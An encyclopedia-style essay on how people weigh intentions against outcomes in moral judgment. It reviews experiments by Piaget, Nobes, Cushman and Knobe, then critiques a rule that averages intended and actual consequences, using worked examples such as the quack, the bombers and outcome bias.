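According to *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found in 1932 that young children thought it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a very small one on purpose. Older children thought the opposite. Piaget believed this was because young children see morality as obeying adults, who punish bad results, while older children see it as a set of standards that equals agree on, which leads them to consider other people's points of view.

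In two often-cited experiments, Charles Helwig, Philip Zelazo and their colleagues asked children and adults whether an act was okay when its outcome differed from what was intended. In one, a girl wants to stroke an animal but hits it by mistake, or wants to hit it but strokes it. In the other, a boy means to give his friend a puppy but gives him a tarantula, or the other way round. In the animal experiment, 81 percent of the children and 75 percent of the adults judged by the outcome alone. In the puppy experiment, 69 percent of the children and 92 percent of the adults did. The children's results seemed to support the view that people learn to consider intentions as they grow up, but the adults' results are hard to believe if that view is right.

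Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016), in *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*, suspected the question's wording was responsible. The experimenters had asked, for example, "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" Someone who thinks badly of Kevin for trying to frighten his friend can still say yes, because giving a friend a puppy is not wrong.

To test this, the researchers told stories from both experiments to 138 children aged four to eight and to 31 adults. Each person heard four stories, all of them about failed attempts or harmful accidents. For two of the stories they were asked the original question, and for the other two they were asked whether the child in the story was good, bad or just okay. The original question closely reproduced the earlier results, and 96 percent of the judgments followed the outcome. With the new question, only 26 percent of the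 judgments did.

Age still made a difference with the new question. About 46 percent of four- to five-year-olds' judgments followed the outcome, compared with 29 percent at five to six, 16 percent at seven to eight and 12 percent among adults. These results support Piaget's claim that children come to rely more on intentions, but suggest most of the change happens years earlier than he thought. A later paper, *The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, also allows that young children may be more influenced by outcomes than adults are, though it discusses other explanations.

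Rewording this question had less effect on people's answers about punishment. They based punishment on the outcome 48 percent of the time with the original wording and 36 percent with the new one. Some of these answers may have been predictions about what parents would do if they saw only the hurt animal or the frightened friend. When people had based a punishment on the outcome, Nobes and colleagues asked whether the parents should still punish the child if they knew what the child had been trying to do. The youngest children changed to an intention-based answer 72 percent of the time, and adults 93 percent.

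The two wordings also differ in subject: "Is Kevin good or bad?" is about an agent, while "Is it okay to give Rob a puppy?" is about a kind of act, without Kevin's reasons for doing it. A consequentialist who thinks only results make acts right can still answer that Kevin is bad. Neither question is about whether Kevin acted wrongly on that occasion, so neither result shows which standard of right action people accept.

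### Adding or averaging

The experiments with children show whether intention or outcome matters more, but not how people combine the two. Lane and Anderson (1976) studied this with ratings of gratitude in *Integration of Intention and Outcome in Moral Judgment*. A researcher can describe benefactors, varying their intentions and the value of their help separately, and can add conditions in which people learn about only one of the two.

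These extra conditions are needed to tell adding from averaging. The following ratings, on a scale from 0 to 20, are invented for a person who gives equal weight to intention and value.

| What the person knows about the value | Weak intention to help (2) | Moderate intention (10) | Strong intention (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (4) | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Medium (10) | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| High (16) | 9 | 13 | 17 |
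| Nothing | 2 | 10 | 18 |

If we draw a line for each of the first three rows, the lines are parallel, because gratitude rises by 4 at each step whatever the value of the help. But a person who *added* points for intention to points for value would also produce parallel lines, because each improvement in the intention would be worth the same number of points whatever else the person knew. We therefore cannot tell from parallel lines which rule someone is using.

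The last row can distinguish averaging from adding. When people know only the intention, they have nothing to average it with, so the line for intention alone is steeper than the line for medium value and crosses it. Learning that the help had medium value raises gratitude toward a halfhearted benefactor from 2 to 6 but lowers it toward a devoted one from 18 to 14. Adding could not produce this result, because the same information would have to add points in one case and subtract them in the other. A crossover like this is therefore evidence for averaging.

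Gratitude, however, is a response to a benefit, usually from the person who received it, and does not require wrongdoing. The rule for how grateful people feel may therefore differ from the one they use to decide how much blame or punishment someone deserves.

Later work applied the same method to blame and punishment. In *Moral Algebra of Harm and Recompense*, Hommers and Anderson cite experiments by Surber (1977) and others to support an averaging rule for punishment. In Hommers and Anderson's own experiments, students imagined that another stamp collector had ruined some of their stamps. He had either spilled a drink despite being careful, ignored a warning about an open inkpot, or poured ink on the stamps in a rage. The students rated how much punishment he deserved.

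The lines for different amounts of damage were again roughly parallel. In the second experiment, with ten students, the researchers also gave some information on its own. When the students learned that the collector had ruined two stamps, they punished the accident more than when they knew nothing about the damage, but they punished the deliberate attack less. Averaging predicts this crossover. The crossover also suggests that students who were told nothing about the damage did not assume a particular amount and average it in, because doing so would have tended to make the crossover disappear.

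The punishment also depended on what the collector did afterwards. Replacing the stamps reduced it several times as much as causing mild rather than severe damage did. Hommers and Anderson call this paradoxical because the replacement stamps were worth no more than the ruined ones. A rule based only on intention and outcome would omit the effect of replacing the stamps.

In *The Development of Perspective Taking*, Dixon and Moore (1990) tested a further prediction of averaging. They told children about a boy who empties his toy box, either to clean his room, out of curiosity, or to make a mess, and then either finds some money or breaks a lamp. The children judged the boy and said how his mother would judge him. Among the children who were best at taking her perspective, the boy's intention made a larger difference to the judgment they attributed to her when she did not know the outcome.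 Averaging predicts this because intention gets all the weight when it is the only thing she has to consider.

These children also thought that the mother would care more about the outcome than they did, and less about the intention. This may not be a difference in *w*, because Dixon and Moore point out that their experiment cannot separate the weight of a factor from the range of values it takes. Suppose that intention and damage both have weights of 0.5, but the intentions in the stories differ by 16 points and the damage by only 4. Intention will then change the rating by 8 points and damage by 2, so intention will look four times as important even though the weights are equal.

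This averaging also differs from the averaging rule described earlier. Hommers and Anderson's students averaged the damage with how much the stamp collector was at fault, which includes what he should have foreseen. The collector who ignored a warning did not intend to ruin anything, yet he is in the middle of the fault scale, which Hommers and Anderson call "culpa". The earlier rule uses only what the collector was aiming at, so it cannot distinguish him from the careful collector.

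### Wrong, or deserving punishment?

How much weight people give the outcome also depends on which moral judgment they are making. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, reviews a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal while working with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman separately varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would do so, and whether it did. What she wanted and what she believed each affected how wrong people thought her act was, but the outcome made almost no difference. All three affected how much people blamed her.

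Cushman and colleagues describe a similar pattern with two nannies who each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a locked car on a hot day. The first car's vents happen to stay open and the baby survives, but the second car's vents close automatically and the baby dies. People tend to judge the acts equally wrong and the nannies about equally bad, but they would punish the second nanny much more.

The people in these experiments judged wrongness almost entirely by the agent's state of mind, but they blamed and punished unlucky agents more. This is almost the reverse of Moore's view that bad luck can make an act wrong but does not make the agent blameworthy. If the participants average at all, *w* is close to 1 when they judge wrongness and lower when they decide on a punishment.

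Cushman suggests that people judge harmful acts through two separate mental processes. They use one to identify who caused the harm and the other to assess what that person wanted and believed. A simpler theory is that people gather all of this information before making a single judgment. The theories' predictions differ most clearly for cases where the two processes could interfere with each other.

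Suppose a man shoots at someone and misses, and lightning then kills the victim. People blame and punish the gunman less than if the victim had survived. On the two-process account, the death prompts people to look for its cause, which they find in the lightning rather than the gunman. An averaging rule cannot easily explain this result. The shot did not cause the death, so the gunman's intention and the consequences of his act are the same in both cases.

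In brain imaging studies, people show more activity in regions associated with mental conflict when they judge harmful accidents than when they judge deliberate harms. Failed attempts do not produce a similar increase compared with harmless acts. Cushman and colleagues infer that a harmful outcome prompts us to condemn whoever caused it, and that we have to overcome this response to excuse an accident. A failed attempt causes no harm, so nothing conflicts with the judgment that the person meant harm. The researchers also cite evidence that autistic adults tend to judge accidents more harshly than other people do but judge failed attempts the same way, while some patients with damage to the front of the brain judge failed attempts more leniently but accidents the same way. They say that research on which parts of the brain are involved is still unsettled.

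Cushman and colleagues tested children aged four to eight. In the stories, Jack throws a ball at the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, while Cliff throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. Children began to rely on intentions at a younger age when judging whether the boys were naughty than when deciding on punishments, and their judgments of naughtiness then limited their punishments. The researchers conclude that children acquire a new idea of wrongness, and do not merely get better at understanding other people's minds. The age at which this happens is somewhat uncertain, because Nobes and colleagues found that the wording of a question can make children seem to ignore intentions.

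### Hank at the switch

In most of these experiments, the researchers say what the person in the story intended. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to infer intentions from what someone did. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a mathematical model that estimates what someone intended and then how permissible people will find the act.

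The model represents the agent's decision as a diagram of the available choices, what each would cause and how much the agent values each result. It assumes that the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value. A result counts as intended if removing it from the diagram would change which plan is best, and as a side effect otherwise.

Suppose Hank is the bystander who turns the trolley onto the side track, so that it kills one person instead of five. He would still throw the switch if the one person were not going to die, so the death is a side effect. He would have no reason to throw it if the five were not in danger, so he intends to save them. For the looped track, where the trolley must hit the one person to stop, the model implies that Hank intends to hit the person but not to kill him. This is the same narrow description of intention that caused the closeness problem for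 double effect. The paper suggests that intending to hit him may be enough to explain why people in an earlier study judged the loop less permissible.

Because we may not know what Hank wants, the model starts with many possible versions of him, a few of whom want people dead, and removes those who would not have thrown the switch. The remaining versions indicate how likely it is that he intended harm. Most of them want to save lives if Hank saves five strangers by killing one, but many more want people dead if he saves one stranger by killing five.

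In a test of the model, 100 people read 11 versions of the side-track case. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Hank threw the switch in every version, and people said whether this was permissible and whether he did it "in order to" kill those on the side track. They found throwing the switch more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer, and less permissible when the person who died was Hank's brother.

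The full model predicts how many people will say that the act was permissible:

permissibility = *w* × (score for intention) + (1 − *w*) × (score for lives)

The score for intention goes down as it becomes more likely that Hank intended harm, and the score for lives goes up with the number saved minus the number killed. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The authors used a weight of *w* = 0.8, so intention counts four times as much as lives. If Hank saves five by killing one, the score for lives is about 0.77. If there is also a 10 percent chance that he intended harm, the score for intention is about 0.80, and the model predicts that about 80 percent of people will find the act permissible. If he kills five to save one, the score for lives falls to 0.23. If the chance that he intended harm is now 60 percent, the score for intention is about 0.11, and the prediction is about 13 percent. (The 10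 and 60 percent are chosen for illustration.)

The model's predictions fitted the answers closely overall, with a correlation of 0.97. The paper also plots what people would say if they considered only intentions or only lives, but it gives no correlation for either, so it is hard to say how much combining the two improves the fit. The figure of 0.8 is also less precise than it looks, because a reduced version of the model with three parameters, none of them *w*, still had a correlation of 0.95.

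The model's score for lives uses the *expected* number saved and killed, so the model also does not quite average intended and actual consequences. Everything in the stories happens as expected; no one, for example, turns the trolley onto an apparently empty track and kills a hidden worker. The experiment therefore shows that people consider a plan's expected results as well as the agent's aim, but it does not show how they would respond to bad luck. The two terms are also not independent, because the number of deaths Hank was willing to cause is evidence about what he wanted.

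### The chairman and the environment

That kind of dependence is reasonable, because people's choices are evidence of their aims. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe found a kind that is harder to justify. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a plan that will increase profits. One group read that the plan would also harm the environment, and the other read that it would help the environment. In both stories the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The plan goes ahead, with the expected effects.

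Of those who read that the plan did harm, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read that it helped, 77 percent said he had not helped intentionally. In both stories he foresees the effect and is indifferent to it, so the difference in answers seems to come from whether the effect was good or bad.

This is a problem for any rule that treats intention and outcome as independent inputs, because the outcome may affect the judgment twice, once directly and once by changing the intention people attribute to the chairman. Suppose a person gives intention a weight of 0.8 and outcome a weight of 0.2, and scores the harm to the environment as −10 and the benefit as 10. If the person treats the harm as fully intended, the chairman's act scores (0.8 × −10) + (0.2 × −10), or −10. If the person treats the benefit as unintended and scores the intention as 0,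 the act scores (0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 10), or 2. Changing the outcome by 20 points therefore changes the score by 12. A researcher who assumed that the intention was the same in both stories would conclude that the outcome has a weight of 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6, when the person gives it a weight of 0.2.

In the best recent replication, *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) presented the two stories to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. About 90 percent said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, but fewer than 8 percent said that he intentionally helped it, an even larger difference than in Knobe's experiment. On a scale from 1 to 6, his average rating was 5.2 for blame when the plan did harm and 2.4 for praise when it helped. People who called the harm intentional blamed him more (5.3) than those who did not (3.7).

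The effect was stronger in women than in men and in managers than in other people, and weaker in first-generation immigrants. Personality made no clear difference. The paper presents these comparisons as exploratory and concludes that almost certainly no single explanation accounts for how everyone thinks about the chairman.

Evidence from other countries is less uniform. *The Dual Process model* describes the Knobe effect as highly robust across different stories and age groups, and Knobe himself argues that people's philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. But *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures* (Robbins, Shepard and Rochat, 2017) reports differences between cultures. An Iranian study published in 2025, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect"), used eight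 harmful and eight helpful scenarios with 416 university students and did not find the effect.

Only 26 students read each Iranian scenario, so the study could easily have missed a small or moderate effect. But if the students had answered as the Germans did, about 24 of 26 would have called a harmful side effect intentional, and only about 2 of 26 would have said the same of a helpful one. A difference that large would have shown up even in groups this small. Either the effect was much weaker among these students, or it depends on details that the new scenarios changed. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it used both a different population and different stories.

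Researchers also disagree about why the effect occurs. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) note one explanation based on how the agent trades off harms against benefits. The chairman accepts harm to the environment in exchange for profits, but when the environment benefits, there is no harm to accept. Others think people guess at attitudes the story does not mention, such as contempt for those who will suffer. On either account, people may be responding to a real difference between the two chairmen rather than simply reading an intention into a bad result.

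Knobe's use of the word *intentionally* also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, knowingly causing an effect can be enough to count as causing it intentionally. If we should use the word that way, the chairman intentionally harmed the environment in one story and intentionally helped it in the other, so most people were wrong only about the help. If an effect is intentional only when someone aims at it, he did neither intentionally, and most people were wrong only about the harm. Asking what he was trying to achieve, or what he acted "in order to" bring about, avoids some of this confusion.

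We should be careful about inferring what people think is bad from what they judge to be intentional. Quillien (2025), in *Intention judgments are not a reliable measure of intuitive preferences*, discusses an experiment about a newspaper editor who publishes an article only to sell more copies, knowing that it will affect how many people believe in God. People were slightly more likely to say that he intended the effect when the article reduced belief. The experimenters inferred that people think reducing belief in God is bad. As his title indicates, Quillien rejects this kind of inference. Even if people see bad effects as more intentional, an effect might also seem intentional for other reasons.

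### From common judgments to moral standards

These experiments cannot establish how much intentions *ought* to count. Even if a hundred people judge Hank as if his intention were four times as important as the number of lives, they might all be making the same mistake. We would also have to decide which of their judgments to follow, since people give outcomes more weight when they assign punishment than when they judge whether an act was wrong.

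The experiments can still matter to arguments that rely on claims about what people think. Defenders of Moore say that calling Alice's act wrong sounds absurd only because we hear "wrong" as "blameworthy". But if people used the two words the same way, Cushman should have found that a bad outcome affected judgments of wrongness as much as judgments of blame, and he did not. This makes the defenders' explanation less convincing, but it does not refute Moore's standard, because he could say that people are mistaken about what makes an act wrong.

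The Knobe effect also gives both sides of the debate about double effect reason to be cautious about what people call intentional. Suppose most people say the tactical bomber killed the children intentionally. That would not show that he intended their deaths as a means, since people might say the same about any terrible side effect. Nor would it show that he is no different from the terror bomber. The word people use doesn't determine whether the deaths are part of his plan.

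On the two-process account, one part of our thinking leads us to condemn both nannies equally, and another leads us to condemn the one whose car closed its vents. This may explain why philosophers have found moral luck so puzzling. Explaining where a judgment comes from does not by itself show that it is wrong, though some people will conclude that we should distrust the part that responds to the baby's death. Punishing the second nanny more harshly might be mere anger, or it might serve some purpose, as Tomasik argued when he defended heavier penalties for drivers who hit someone. To decide which, we need to know what punishment is for and what effects it has.

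## Averaging intended and actual consequences as a moral standard

A woman who tries to poison her husband and fails seems to have done something wrong, even though nobody is hurt. A driver who neglects his brakes and kills a child seems to have more to answer for than one who neglects them and gets home safely, even though neither meant any harm. A standard that looks only at results finds nothing wrong with the poisoner's act, and one that looks only at aims cannot tell the two drivers apart. The averaging rule counts both. It gives an act the score

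*M* = *wI* + (1 − *w*)*A*

where *I* is the value of what the agent intended, *A* is the value of the act's actual consequences, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Psychologists have used averaging to describe how people judge. As a moral standard, the rule would say how good or bad an act really is.

Suppose each life saved counts as 1, each life lost as −1 and doing nothing as 0. If *w* is 0.5, the failed poisoning scores −0.5, because the woman intends a death but causes none. The fatal accident also scores −0.5, because the driver causes a death he does not intend. A successful murder scores −1. This ordering is attractive because murder scores worst and the other two acts are still open to criticism.

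An act's average score does not by itself determine whether the act is wrong. Consequentialists usually call an act wrong if the agent could have done something better, but an alternative that the agent did not perform has no intended value until we specify why the agent would have done it. For example, the poisoner could have thrown the powder away out of remorse or out of fear of the police. The simplest solution is to compare each act with doing nothing, so that a negative score counts against the act.

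### Luck in how things turn out

Unless *w* is 1, the score depends partly on luck. This conflicts with the control principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states as follows: we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. We therefore should not judge two people differently if they differ only in matters beyond their control. Suppose two gunmen fire with the same aim and skill, but one intended victim trips and the bullet passes over her. The murderer scores −1 and the other gunman scores −*w*, a difference of 1 − *w* that is entirely due to the trip.

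Kant would have objected to that difference. He wrote that a good will would shine like a jewel even if it accomplished nothing. In *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel argues that we do not actually judge people by their will alone. A driver who has neglected his brakes will blame himself only slightly if he never has to stop suddenly, but if he hits and kills a child he will blame himself for the death, even though his negligence is the same in both cases. Similarly, whether a shooter seems guilty of murder or only attempted murder can depend on whether a bird flies into the path of the bullet.

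Nagel argues that moral judgments based on actual consequences are not merely emotional reactions to bad news, because people can make them before they know what happened. Someone who has left a baby in a bath with the water running knows, on the way upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not.

Yet Nagel does not reject the control principle. He thinks it is more than a generalization that a few counterexamples could refute, because whenever we notice that something was outside a person's control, we become less willing to judge the person for it. He also thinks the principle undermines judgments of intention if we apply it consistently. For example, a man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have lived harmlessly if he had left Germany for Argentina in 1930. Joel Feinberg pointed out that a coughing fit can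 interfere with a decision as surely as something can deflect a bullet. Luck therefore affects *I* as well, so setting *w* at 1 would not keep it out of the score. An advocate of averaging can use this point to answer the objection that averaging lets luck into morality, but it is hardly a reason to give luck more influence.

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, argues more directly for counting results. We resent people who cause harm more than those who try and fail, and we feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks Nagel uses "luck" and "control" in unusual senses. A gunman who hits his target controlled what he did, in the normal sense of the word, even though he couldn't control the wind. We also don't call him lucky just because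 no hurricane blew his bullet off course. If Moore is right, the control principle is plausible only as a ban on judging people by freak events.

Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "moral luck", describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams calls agent-regret, which differs from the regret of a bystander and may include a wish to compensate the family. We would think it odd if he felt only what a bystander feels. But we can expect him to feel agent-regret without thinking he acted any worse than an equally careful driver who hit no one, so the feeling does not by itself support a lower score.

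Williams's other well-known example is a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that Williams uses the example to argue that luck can affect whether a choice is rationally justified. This implies that either moral value is sometimes a matter of luck or it is not the supreme kind of value. In a later postscript, Williams accepted that resistance to luck is built into morality and concluded that we should care more about the wider question of how to live. An advocate of averaging has to accept instead that moral value is sometimes a matter of luck, because the rule makes the moral score depend partly on luck.

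### Dee and Dum

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis asks why we punish successful crimes more severely than failed ones. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy. They are equally malicious, try equally hard and expose their victims to the same risk, but Dee hits and Dum misses. We cannot deter success separately from attempts, because people who attempt murder do not separately choose whether to succeed. Lewis allows that Dee's act may have been worse than Dum's because it killed someone. But he says that the agent suffers the punishment, and that the two men are alike as agents. So even if the averaging rule is correct about acts, it does not follow that Dee deserves a longer sentence.

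One common argument for punishing failed attempts less severely is that a failed poisoner should still have something to lose by trying again. Lewis replies that we could punish two attempts more severely than one, whether or not either succeeds. He also rejects the argument that success shows determination. Determined killers do plan more carefully and succeed more often, but success is "very unreliable evidence" of determination, and courts usually have better evidence. Even if older criminals were on average more determined than young ones, it would be unjust to lengthen sentences in proportion to age.

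Lewis then offers his own rationale. He imagines a law that punishes every attempted murder by exposing the criminal to the risk he imposed on his victim. A gunman whose victim had an 80 percent chance of dying would draw from a bundle of eight short straws and two long ones, and be put to death if he drew a short one. Lewis changes this lottery one step at a time. First, an official draws the straws before the trial but keeps the result secret. Next, the official announces the result in advance. The winners then get a short prison sentence, so nobody escapes punishment. A reenactment of the crime replaces the straws. Finally, the crime serves as its own reenactment, so the criminal dies if his victim did and otherwise goes to prison for a short time. That is roughly how we punish murder and attempted murder now (Lewis takes no position on the death penalty and invites readers to substitute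 another maximum). He claims that none of these steps makes a significant difference to justice.

If this is how punishment works, Dee is no guiltier than Dum and was just unlucky. A state could therefore punish successful crimes more severely than failed attempts even if the correct value of *w* were 1. Lewis doubts that this practice is just but admits he cannot explain what is wrong with it. Legal reformers have sometimes abandoned it. The American Model Penal Code, for example, prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes for at least some offenses.

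Experiments by Kneer and Machery, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that many people agree with Lewis about blame once they see both cases. Participants who compared two stories that differed only in outcome tended to find the agents equally blameworthy. Those who read only one story blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, but almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent.

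Matt Talbert raises a further difficulty. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In another case the victim is hardier, and it takes both bullets to kill him. How much each assassin contributed depends on which theory of causation is correct, but Talbert finds it hard to believe that we need such a theory to know how blameworthy they are. Applying the averaging rule does require one. If actual consequences are those that would not otherwise have come about, neither assassin in the first case makes a difference, because the other bullet would have killed the victim anyway. At *w* = 0.5, each therefore scores −0.5, the same as if he had missed, while each assassin in the second case scores −1.

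### A formula without an advocate

Philosophers who accept moral luck rarely say how much it matters. Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* argues that luck in results can "partially determine" how blameworthy someone is. This is compatible with averaging, but also with many other formulas. The agent–deed–consequence model, on which people consider the agent, the deed and its consequences, is closer to averaging. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recommends it for self-driving cars as both a description of moral judgment and a normative account. But the model has three components, and judging the deed is different from judging either the aim or the result.

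Nobody seems to have defended a fixed average of intended and actual value as a standard of right action, so the calculations below apply the formula directly and do not come from a published critique.

One could also arrive at the formula through uncertainty about ethics. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) sets out a procedure for an agent that does not know which moral theory is true. The agent multiplies each theory's score for an act by its credence in that theory (its degree of confidence, from 0 to 1), adds the results and divides by the total credence. Someone whose credence is *w* in a theory of intended consequences and 1 − *w* in a theory of actual consequences would get *M*, provided that the two theories score acts on comparable scales. Here *w* measures the judge's own uncertainty. Averaging might be a sensible way to hedge, but it does not make the average the correct moral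 standard, because being unsure which of two theories is true does not imply that a compromise between them is true.

### Good luck in exchange for malice

Suppose a woman sees a man standing on a bridge, thinks he is about to jump and grabs his arm. He was only taking a photograph, and she startles him so that he falls to his death. Somebody else tries to kill an enemy by pushing him in front of a bus, but the push moves him out of the way of a falling wall and saves his life. With *w* at 0.5, the woman scores (1 − 1) ÷ 2 and the would-be murderer scores (−1 + 1) ÷ 2, so both get 0, the same score as someone who stays at home.

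A different weight would give them different scores. If *w*, the weight on intended consequences, is 0.8, the woman scores 0.6 and the would-be murderer −0.6. But good luck can still make up for malice. Someone who tries to kill one person and accidentally saves *k* people scores (1 − *w*)*k* − *w*, which is 0 when *k* = *w* ÷ (1 − *w*). Offsetting an attempted murder takes one accidental rescue at a weight of 0.5, four at 0.8 and nine at 0.9. Only a weight of 1 prevents this, and at that weight actual consequences no longer count.

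An advocate could point out that consequentialists who count malice as part of the outcome face a similar problem, since saving a life can outweigh malice on their view too. But they can still list the malice as a separate bad part of the outcome, whereas an *M* of 0 could describe an attempted murder, a botched rescue or an evening when nothing happened.

### The quack's thousand patients

A single large number can dominate an average, and there is no limit to what people can intend. Suppose a quack intends to save 1,000 lives with his own tonic. His first patient, who would have recovered without it, dies of the tonic, and he treats no one else. A competent doctor intends to save one patient and does. At *w* = 0.5, the quack scores (1,000 − 1) ÷ 2, or 499.5, while the doctor scores 1.

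The doctor scores 1 whatever the weight *w*, because her intended and actual results are the same. The quack scores 1,001*w* − 1, which is higher than her score unless *w* is below about 0.002. With equal weights, someone who sticks pins in a globe hoping to kill all eight billion people scores −4 billion, while a successful murderer scores −1. If we have to take people's word for what they intend, they can claim a larger aim as easily as a smaller one.

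One remedy is to count only whether an aim is good or bad, so that *I* is always 1, 0 or −1. The quack then scores 0, which is still too high. But a plot to kill a thousand people then has the same intended value as a plot to kill one.

A better fix is to multiply the value of the aim by its chance of success. If the tonic has a one-in-a-million chance of working, the quack's aim is worth only 0.001 and his score is about −0.5. That chance has to come from the evidence, as it did for the doctor's drugs, because the quack may be certain that his tonic works. If the rule also counts the harm the tonic was likely to do, its first term becomes the expected value of the act, and the rule no longer uses his intention.

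### A discount on side effects

Because *I* leaves out side effects, the rule counts them only once, in *A*. Suppose a plan achieves its intended gain *G* and also causes a foreseen harm *H* as a side effect. The actual value is *G* − *H*, so

*M* = *wG* + (1 − *w*)(*G* − *H*) = *G* − (1 − *w*)*H*

If intended and actual consequences are weighted equally, averaging them counts an unintended harm at half its actual size. A plan that achieves its intended gain of 30 but also causes an unintended harm of 40 scores 10, even though it leaves the world worse off by 10.

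If the harm is a means, it is part of what the agent intends, so it counts in full under the rule. The tactical bomber and the terror bomber therefore get different scores even if their raids have the same results.

| Raid | Intended value | Actual value | *M* at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical bomber, gain 50, harm 40 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Terror bomber, gain 50, harm 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tactical bomber, gain 30, harm 40 | 30 | −10 | 10 |
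| Terror bomber, gain 30, harm 40 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

This resembles the doctrine of double effect, and it might appeal to someone who likes the doctrine but wants to avoid an absolute prohibition. But the rule separates the bombers in the wrong way. Defenders of double effect require a stronger justification when a harm is a means. Under the averaging rule, the terror bomber only has to do more good than harm, as he would under ordinary consequentialism, while the tactical bomber may cause almost twice as much harm as good. The tactical bomber's raid with a gain of 30 and a harm of 40 would fail the doctrine's fourth condition, because the gain is not a proportionate reason for the harm.

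The rule also inherits the problem of closeness. Suppose the terror bomber, strictly speaking, intends only that the civilians seem dead. Their actual deaths are then a side effect, his intended value rises from 10 to 50, and his score in the larger raid rises from 10 to 30. The whole difference between him and the tactical bomber depends on how we describe his aim.

### Before the result is known

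People deciding what to do don't know the actual value of any option. At most, they can work out its expected value. If a rule averaged *expected* and actual value, with weight *w* on expected value, the score they should anticipate for an act would be *w* times its expected value plus (1 − *w*) times its expected value, which is just its expected value. As long as the probabilities are accurate, such a rule recommends the same choices whatever the weight. The weight changes only how we judge acts afterwards, when some people have been lucky and others have not.

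Averaging intended and actual value can change the choice. In the case of the doctor with three drugs, drug A is certain to bring relief worth 80, so it scores 80 at any weight. She would prescribe drug B in the hope of a cure worth 100, but its expected value is −450, so its expected score is 100*w* − 450(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight on intended value. This is −175 if the weights are equal, and it exceeds 80 only if *w* is greater than 530 ÷ 550, or about 0.964. If the test makes it 95 percent likely that B is the cure, B's expected value rises to 45, and its expected score exceeds A's once *w* is above about 0.64.

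The drug example makes the rule look safer than it is, because the possible death is so much worse than the possible cure is good. The two rescue plans show the rule's weakness more clearly. The ambitious plan aims to save 100 people and has an expected value of 5, while the cautious plan aims to save 20 and has an expected value of 18. With equal weights, the expected score is 52.5 for the ambitious plan and 19 for the cautious one. The rule favors the ambitious plan at any *w* above 0.14, even though it saves 13 fewer people on average. An emergency service that trained its teams by this rule would reward them for aiming high, even when their plans were unlikely to succeed.

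### What results reveal about a decision

Averaging is much easier to defend as a way to estimate how well someone makes decisions. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) argue that a result has no direct bearing on whether a decision was good, because the person could not have known it at the time. But it can matter indirectly, because we often don't know what the decision maker knew. If a space shuttle explodes, it is reasonable to suspect at first that somebody decided badly. We can also use results to learn about the probabilities in a series of similar choices. For example, you can learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it, but there is nothing to learn this way if you already know the deck is ordinary and you put each card back.

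Statisticians have a formula for combining what we thought beforehand with what happened. Let *m* be our estimate of the average value of a person's decisions before we see any results, and let *s*² be the variance of that estimate, which measures how unsure we are. Each result also depends on luck, which has a variance of *v*. If both follow a bell curve and the results are independent of one another, then after *n* results with an average of *x* the best estimate is

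(1 − *k*)*m* + *kx*, where *k* = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *v*/*n*)

If *s*² is 1 and *v* is 9, *k* is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1, after one result. It rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5, after nine results and to 0.9 after eighty-one. Suppose a surgeon's training and reasoning lead us to expect her decisions to be worth 5 each. If her first result is worth 2, we should lower our estimate only to 4.7. If her first nine results average 2, we should lower it to 3.5.

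This justifies an average, and even a weight of one half, but only after nine results and only with these variances. The weight depends on our evidence, so it differs from case to case. The formula also doesn't include the intended value of an act. A surgeon's aims are relevant to *m*, since one who wants her patients dead will probably make worse decisions for them, but a quack's hope of saving a thousand lives doesn't raise our estimate. The formula estimates how well an agent decides. We can use that estimate to decide whether to let the surgeon operate again, but not to determine whether her last operation was right.

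If we know everything relevant about how someone decided, *s*² and *k* are both 0, so results should make no difference. Baron and Hershey tested whether people follow this rule by asking 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that will relieve a man's pain and is expected to add five years to his life, but kills 8 percent of patients. The students had all the physician's information. On average, they rated the decision 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 higher after a success. In further experiments, participants took outcomes into account even though they said they should not.

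### Training a fisherwoman

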